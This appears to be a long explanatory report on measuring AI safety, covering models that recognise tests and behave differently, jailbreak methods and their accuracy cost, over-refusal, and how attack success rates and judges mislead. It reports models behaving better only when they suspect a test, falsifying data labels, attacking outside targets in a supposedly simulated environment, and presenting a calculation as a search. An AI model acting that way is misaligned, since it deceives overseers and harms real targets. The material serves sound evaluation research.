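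Natural-looking prompts alone would not stop models from recognising tests, because models also recognise tests that contain no jailbreaks. On a question about authenticity, Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores of at least 0.95 to a general-knowledge test and a cybersecurity test. Wording probably still plays a part, and one of the researchers' 20 questions was whether an exchange had the informal tone and spontaneous phrasing of a natural one.

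*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A well-written message from an invented customer may therefore still look like a test if no real customer would want the task done.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic examined this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one indicating that the model was being tested and the other that it was not, and subtracted the model's internal states for the second from those for the first. This gave them a direction, a list of numbers that roughly represents being tested. They suppressed this direction while an automated auditor tried to make the model misbehave.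 As a control, they also suppressed unrelated directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

The researchers tried four test-related directions. Suppressing the one that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions had much smaller effects.

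Suppression made almost no difference in other tests. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, as did sycophancy and cooperation with requests to deceive a user. These results are less conclusive than they look because suppression did not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, Anthropic still found frequent signs of this awareness in the model's internal states, although the model's output almost never mentioned it any more.

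Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or it may recognize misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case a real attacker's request would raise the same suspicion. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same direction during real attempts at misuse. If it were as active there as in tests, the second explanation would be more likely.

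Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a similar result in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding such remarks to open-weight models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Both findings could be true, because an obviously harmful request may prompt both the remark and the refusal without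 one causing the other.

The effect may also depend on which kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one model, Qwen3-32B, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less safe than it is.

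### Evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model mentioned being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one test, OpenAI simulated deployment using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with software imitating the tools. In another, Apollo Research put the model in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

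| Test | Model | Runs in which the model mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's environments, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's environments, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's environments, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The much lower rates came from the test that reused real conversations, but the tasks also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of realism alone. The imitation was also imperfect. When a judge model compared Astra's simulated turns with the originals, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

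In the coding test, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra behaved better only when it suspected a test. This is good evidence that stated awareness does not explain the improvement, but awareness that Astra never put into words still could.

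Apollo was more cautious. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra had often suspected it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days for its work, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse, because it thinks its actions have no real victims. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave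 in real use. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

### Which tests depend on realism

Suppose the online bookshop's tester sends a request for an ending in Morse code, and the chatbot refuses because no real customer writes that way. The same text would look just as odd coming from an attacker, so the chatbot should refuse the attacker too. In a test of refusal under attack, refusing a prompt because it looks odd is part of the defence.

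That argument holds only if the clue is in the attack itself. A tester's set-up can contain clues that an attacker's conversation would lack, such as missing background instructions, a shop with only three books, or a customer called Test User. A chatbot that refused the Morse code prompt because of those clues might still answer it in the real shop. Testers can therefore use prompts as odd as they like, but should send them through a faithful copy of the product.

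Now suppose the bookshop lets its chatbot look up orders but forbids it to read the attached gift messages. The tester wants to know whether the chatbot follows this rule when nobody seems to be checking. This test has no attacker, and a strange prompt could ruin it, because the chatbot has to treat the situation as an ordinary working day. Realism is essential to tests of this sort, which include OpenAI's coding simulation and Apollo's environments.

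A simple calculation shows how far such a test can go wrong. Let *r* be the rate at which the chatbot reads gift messages in real use, and let *a* be the share of tests that it recognises. If it never misbehaves in a test that it recognises, and is otherwise unaffected, then:

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

If *r* is 2% and *a* is 40%, the measured rate is 1.2%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If *a* is 95%, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the tester may conclude that the chatbot obeys.

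A tester can't determine whether a model recognizes tests just by counting its remarks about testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from real use. A model can therefore register the difference without mentioning it, although an internal difference doesn't prove that the model acts on it.

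Better test design should help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool on top of Petri, the auditing software, to simulate realistic deployment environments. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom thezvi quotes, thinks models mostly recognise tests because the set-ups share familiar language and components. If he is right, more varied and believable set-ups would remove much of the problem. Hobbhahn is less optimistic and says it is getting harder to distinguish a truly aligned model from one that is responding to the test.

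Reusing real conversations may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues found that models' guesses about whether a conversation was real use depended on which model had written the replies. All the models they tried, for example, rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini. The difference remained even when the researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation with new ones from the model that would judge it. A tester who uses a new model to continue an old conversation may therefore leave traces of the earlier model.

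### Jailbreaks that produce poor answers

Judges usually find it easier to tell whether a reply looks harmful than whether its instructions would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition maths, and made models treat these subjects as forbidden.

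The researchers made a model refuse by instructing it to refuse the subject, training it on examples of refusal, or rewriting maths problems around sinister topics so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. The instruction alone made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the school problems. The researchers then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were correct.

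If *B* is the accuracy of the model without any restriction and *J* is its accuracy on the questions that a jailbreak got it to answer, then:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Refusals don't affect *J*, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from the attack's success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a tax of 91% means it solves about 8% of those it answers.

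These are results for Llama 3.1 70B with the instruction to refuse:

| Attack | What it does | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing instruction | Tells the model that it may answer after all | None on biosecurity or school maths |
| Many-shot | Puts a long series of sample answers before the question | Little on biosecurity or school maths |
| MultiJail | Translates the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili | Over 40% on the hardest competition maths |
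| TAP | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly, exploring several versions | Over 40% on the hardest competition maths |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly | Up to 91% on school maths, over 80% on the hardest competition maths |

The tax did not consistently fall as models got larger. For most attacks, it was similarly high on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sinister maths problems, relying on its own safety training to make it refuse. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but the attacks cut its accuracy by up to 26%.

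Stranger prompts did not always lose more accuracy, so the tax does not support making prompts look natural. PAIR had the highest tax, although it writes readable text using role-play, fictional scenarios and emotional appeals. Many-shot prompts had one of the lowest, although they can contain 200 sample exchanges, which hardly any customer would type. Nikolić and colleagues associate large losses with attacks that substantially change the instructions. A tester who wants accurate answers should therefore worry more about how much an attack alters the task than about how odd it looks.

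Testers can't infer the tax from the success rate either. On school maths, TAP succeeded about as often as GCG, the automated search that adds a nonsense string, yet their taxes differed greatly. A wrong answer can also look convincing. In one example, a jailbroken model explained in detail its solution to a problem about smuggled cargo, but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

Suppose one jailbreak gets the bookshop's chatbot to name a murderer 90% of the time, but only 20% of the names are right. Another gets a name 50% of the time, but 80% of those names are right. The first has the higher attack success rate, but it reveals the real ending just 18% of the time, compared with 40% for the second.

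The tester should still report the first jailbreak, because the chatbot failed to refuse and a small change to the prompt might make its answers accurate. Wrong answers can also cause harm, for example when someone asks for a drug dose. But the tester should not describe that jailbreak as revealing 90% of the endings. When the subject is too dangerous or complicated to check directly, the tester can compare the answers with those of a model without safety training, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

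The size of the jailbreak tax on current models is uncertain. The experiments used models from 2024, and solving a maths problem under an artificial ban is different from giving harmful instructions. Nikolić and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier evidence. StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions, while AgentHarm found little loss on multi-step tasks but tried only one jailbreak.

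### Refusing a request because of how it looks

Developers often train a model on the failures a red team finds. If the bookshop trains its chatbot to refuse thousands of crossword clues that ask for endings, the chatbot may learn to avoid revealing endings, or it may learn only to refuse crossword clues. In either case, it would pass if the red team tested it again with more clues about endings.

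The second lesson leads to over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A tester can detect this with a paired harmless prompt, such as a crossword clue whose answer is the capital of France. A clue to the name of the novel's author would be a stricter check, because it keeps the subject as well as the form.

These invented results show why the tester needs both kinds of clue:

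| Chatbot | Refuses clues about endings | Refuses harmless clues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 90% | 1% |
| After learning to protect endings | 99% | 2% |
| After learning to refuse crossword clues | 99% | 95% |

A red team that sends only harmful clues would give the two retrained chatbots the same score. But if 5,000 customers a day ask for help with an ordinary crossword, one chatbot would refuse about 100 of them and the other about 4,750.

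The sinister maths problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* are harmless requests that look harmful. A word problem about adding up bombs has the same answer as one about adding up apples, and that answer doesn't help anyone build a bomb. Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused 92.8% of these problems. The researchers tried up to five subjects for each problem to find one the model would refuse, so this rate is not typical of maths problems on grim subjects.

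They also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns, magic potions and other things that seldom appear in maths lessons, and kept a sinister problem only if the model solved the fantastical version. Claude could therefore do the maths and handle strange subjects. It refused because of the sinister vocabulary, which can also appear in ordinary sentences.

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test suite for over-refusal, in 2023. It combines harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with harmful prompts for contrast. Its prompts are mostly short, plain questions, so a tester checking whether a model also refuses harmless role-play or cipher prompts has to write more pairs.

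Recent models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of excessive refusals than the company's other recent models. In September, OpenAI compared its models on how safely they handled harmful requests and how helpful they were on legitimate ones, and Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental warnings.

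Astra also refused most of a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This suggests that developers can make a model more resistant to attack without causing it to refuse more harmless requests. However, OpenAI's check for over-refusal focuses on sensitive or easily misread topics, so it is weaker evidence about harmless requests in an odd form.

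Avoiding odd prompts would not prevent over-refusal. If the bookshop trained its chatbot only on polite questions meant to make it reveal endings, the chatbot might learn to refuse any polite question about a detective novel. Customers would notice that sooner than a refusal to read Morse code. A better remedy is to train the chatbot on both the attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them, and to test it on other harmless prompts of this kind so that it cannot pass by memorizing the training examples.

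## Reading adversarial scores beside results from ordinary use

The online bookshop's chatbot gives away an ending in response to 10% of crossword clues, but only 1 in 100,000 of all prompts. Both figures are correct because they are failure rates for different sets of prompts. Developers now often publish both kinds of figure for the same model, so readers need to know what each one estimates.

### What an attack success rate estimates

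*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares red teaming with a medical trial. In such a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment might survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers people outside the trial, and it assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to count. Likewise, an attack success rate describes the attempts a tester made, and it is evidence about a model's safety only if those attempts represent something larger.

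The researchers turn the threat model into a three-part statistical definition of the attack success probability, the true value that the measured rate estimates. The success criteria define which replies count as failures. A distribution of goals sets which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets. The conditions cover the rest, such as what the attacker knows and how the tester has set up the model.

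For the bookshop, a failure might be any reply that reveals the murderer. The goals might be the endings of the 500 best-selling detective novels, weighted equally, and the conditions might allow one message from a customer who knows nothing about the shop's filter. If the tester changes any of these, the true value changes, even though the chatbot is the same.

This definition doesn't require prompts to look natural. If a test added that requirement, the measured rate would estimate how often attackers succeed using only natural-looking prompts.

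Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. A precise definition of failure isn't enough. A tester could define a failure as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", and judges would agree on every case, but the rate would not measure safety.

### One try against the best of many

In jailbreak research, "attack success rate" usually means the share of harmful requests for which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Studies differ in how many tries they allow for each request.

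One of the paper's examples is Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its inventors reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, the automated search that adds a nonsense string. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request and used the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it had produced during its search.

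The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at almost every setting. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, so the average hardly changed but more requests had some chance of eventually succeeding.

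Two invented chatbots show why this matters. Each protects the endings of 100 novels:

| Chatbot | Chance of revealing an ending on each try | Endings revealed in one try | Endings revealed in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every novel | 10% | 88% |
| B | 100% for ten novels, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

A one-try test can't tell these chatbots apart, although a patient attacker would get nearly nine times as many endings from the first.

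Retries also affect how impressive a jailbreak looks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries for each method but only one for the plain question. On Llama 2 7B, they reported failure rates of 88% with LAA, the strongest method, and 31% with the plain questions. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model the same 160 plain questions 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a failure for 83% of the questions.

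The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not directly comparable. An attacker using a finished product also may not be able to set the temperature. Still, much of LAA's apparent advantage on that model could have come from the extra tries. An elaborate disguise is worth using only if it works better than a plain request repeated the same number of times.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives both kinds of figure for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On OpenAI's own attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts, a failure rate of 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% would give only about 3%, so the number of attempts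 probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Astra's 0.21% and 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks may also have been harder to resist.

### Whether the prompts and the judge are valid

Another problem is that many of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions are harmless. The category for adult content includes questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult website subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten questions about political activities, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but much of that may come from models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

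The judge can distort the result as well. Let α be the true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate for single replies will be:

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, two equally unsafe models get different scores from a judge that is 80% accurate on both:

| | Model A | Model B |
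|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe replies that the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

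Strange prompts may produce more of these errors. A nonsense string can cause a model to make things up, and some common judges count the invented material as a successful attack. Attacks that use such strings could therefore look more effective than they are. The researchers recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, for each type of attack.

Usage samples are even more exposed to false alarms, because real failures are rare in them. The bookshop's chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day and spoils a novel in response to about 100 of them. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would add about 10,000 false alarms, making the measured rate about 100 times too high. Somebody has to check the flagged replies before the bookshop can trust the figure.

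False alarms also become more likely when an attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that never fails has a 14% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 15 attempts. This problem affects the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI expects scores to vary more when attackers get more attempts, because the model and the judge both have to perform correctly on every attempt. It describes the results, which include a decline from GPT-5.3 Instant, as "directional rather than definitive".

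### Prompts that an older model has already failed

A regression suite is made of prompts that caused some earlier model to fail, so it can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the bookshop has an old chatbot and a new one that are equally safe. Given the same 1,000 clues, each fails on 100, but the two sets of failures are mostly different. If a tester runs both chatbots on the 100 clues that the old one failed, the old one will fail 100 times and the new one perhaps ten times.

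OpenAI built Astra's fixed jailbreak test from prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier GPT models, and it says that the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were to be expected. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, the gap exaggerates the improvement.

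Attackers that adapt to each model avoid most of this problem. OpenAI also ran multi-turn attackers that it had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of progress than its result on the fixed test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic met the same difficulty when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In one test, OpenAI (2025) replayed user messages from conversations in which human red-teamers had looked for weaknesses in other models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had expected this because the prompts targeted its own models, and it warned that the comparison was not like for like. The automatic judge's mistakes affected the results here too. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after the researchers allowed for those mistakes.

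### How developers state the limits of hard tests

OpenAI built the main content tests for GPT-5.5 Instant from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled poorly. It warns in the system card that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." On prompts about gore, the model gave acceptable replies 70.3% of the time, down from 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The drop was statistically significant, which suggests that the new model handles the hard cases worse than the old one did, but it doesn't mean that 30% of ordinary conversations about gore go wrong. The score for hate also fell, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but that drop could be due to chance.

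OpenAI sometimes compares results from a hard test with results from real use. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the share of acceptable replies fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The company also found no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments with users. It plans to investigate why the two results differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic attached similar warnings to their 2025 exercise. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the test environments to be difficult and that the results did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic ran its half of the exercise in simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying its tests covered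 difficult or high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases".

Whether safeguards are on or off is one of the conditions in a threat model, and it can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often it did something unintended, such as making an unauthorised payment:

| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
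|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With standard instructions about when to ask the user for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's in the first comparison and more than a third in the second. The second comparison is closer to what users would experience because it used the default instructions, but the tasks were still deliberately difficult.

### Converting a hard score into a rate in use

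Some researchers have tried to convert scores on hard tests into rates for ordinary use. To test GPT-5.5 Instant for gender bias, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divided the result by ten. The reported score of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to about 0.10 on the prompts themselves. This simple reweighting assumes that the same factor holds for every model.

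Williams and colleagues tried a more careful conversion. They compared earlier GPT-5 models' scores on difficult prompts with the same models' failure rates in real use, fitted a line to the logarithms of both, and used it to predict rates for GPT-5.4. They then compared these predictions with those from OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations through the new model. Replay was more accurate in six of nine categories of disallowed content, including all four in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only two of the other five. Difficult prompts can therefore give a reasonable estimate when the rate has changed little, which is when developers least need a forecast.

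Replay also has weaknesses. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories with large changes.

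Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, including its tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The sample was also narrower than "ordinary use" suggests, because it left out business accounts, developers' API use, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can rarely check such results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

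### Harder tests for harm and over-refusal

In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports tests for both unsafe replies and over-refusal, using single messages on 15 sensitive topics in seven languages:

| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.36% | 0.68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30% | 0.26% |
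| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.05% | 0.09% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, so either column alone would mislead readers about which model is best. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 made fewer unnecessary refusals than its other recent models, but two of them refused less in this test.

The scores are so close to perfect that the tests can no longer show much difference between models. Anthropic keeps them because a sudden drop would reveal a regression. Early in Opus 4.6's training, for example, the harmless prompts revealed a rise in refusals. Anthropic traced the rise to prompts containing images and then reduced those refusals.

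Anthropic has also begun to create harder versions of both sets by rewriting generated prompts in different styles. It makes the harmful requests less explicit and more obscure, so they look more innocent. It gives the harmless ones elaborate justifications and academic framing, which makes them resemble jailbreaks that claim a legitimate purpose. A model that judged requests by their appearance would therefore do badly on both sets.

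OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes another approach, which uses difficult requests from both real use and human red-teaming. Astra responded to them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Collecting prompts from both sources improves coverage, but a single score for the whole collection would depend on the mix, a problem that separate scores for each source avoid. Suppose one model responds safely to 95% of the prompts from real use and 60% of the red-team prompts, while another responds safely to 85% and 80%. If four-fifths of the prompts come from real use, the first model scores higher, 88% to 84%. If four-fifths come from red-teaming, the second scores higher, 81% to 67%.

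### Public programmes that separate the evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separated red teaming from tests of ordinary use in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it announced in 2024. ARIA has three levels. Model testing checks what a system can do, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing studies people using it under ordinary conditions. Field tests can show how people react to a bad answer, which replayed conversations cannot, but they are usually small, so they are likely to miss rare failures.

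The industry consortium MLCommons includes a jailbreak test in its AILuminate safety benchmarks. Maple and colleagues' version reports how often models reply unsafely to harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The difference, about 7.6 percentage points, helps separate the effect of the jailbreaks from the unsafe replies the models would have given anyway. Neither figure measures how often models fail in ordinary use, because every request in the test is harmful.

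The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Under the Act, the testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, which doesn't require an estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes red teaming among the methods for evaluating a model before release and treats monitoring after release as a separate task.

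### Which test answers which question

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their criticism to red teaming that only aims to prove a flaw exists. One genuine example is enough for that, so the tester doesn't need to measure how often attacks succeed. The tester still needs criteria for what counts as a success, but the distribution of goals and the number of tries don't matter.

The other questions about a model need different tests, and the weight each answer deserves depends on the harm. The bookshop may care most about the 100 novels its chatbot spoils each day. If the chatbot could explain how to make a weapon, one determined attacker would matter more than the average customer. The results below are invented but consistent with the earlier examples.

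| Question | Test | What to report | The bookshop's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be broken? | Red teaming with any kind of prompt | A confirmed failure, with the prompt and settings | Yes, a crossword clue revealed an ending |
| At what effort? | Attackers who adapt to the chatbot, with a stated threat model and budget | Success after one, several and many tries, beside plain requests repeated as often | 10% after one clue, 52% after seven and 90% after 22, but 0% for plain requests |
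| How often does it fail in use? | New replies to a random sample of recent conversations, with a person checking every flagged reply | Confirmed failures per 100,000 replies, with a margin of error | 3 failures in 300,000 replies, or 1 per 100,000 (95% interval about 0.2 to 2.9) |
| Does it refuse too much? | Harmless prompts, some typical of customers and some that resemble attacks | A separate refusal rate for each group | 5 of 10,000 ordinary questions (0.05%) and 10 of 1,000 harmless crossword clues (1%) |
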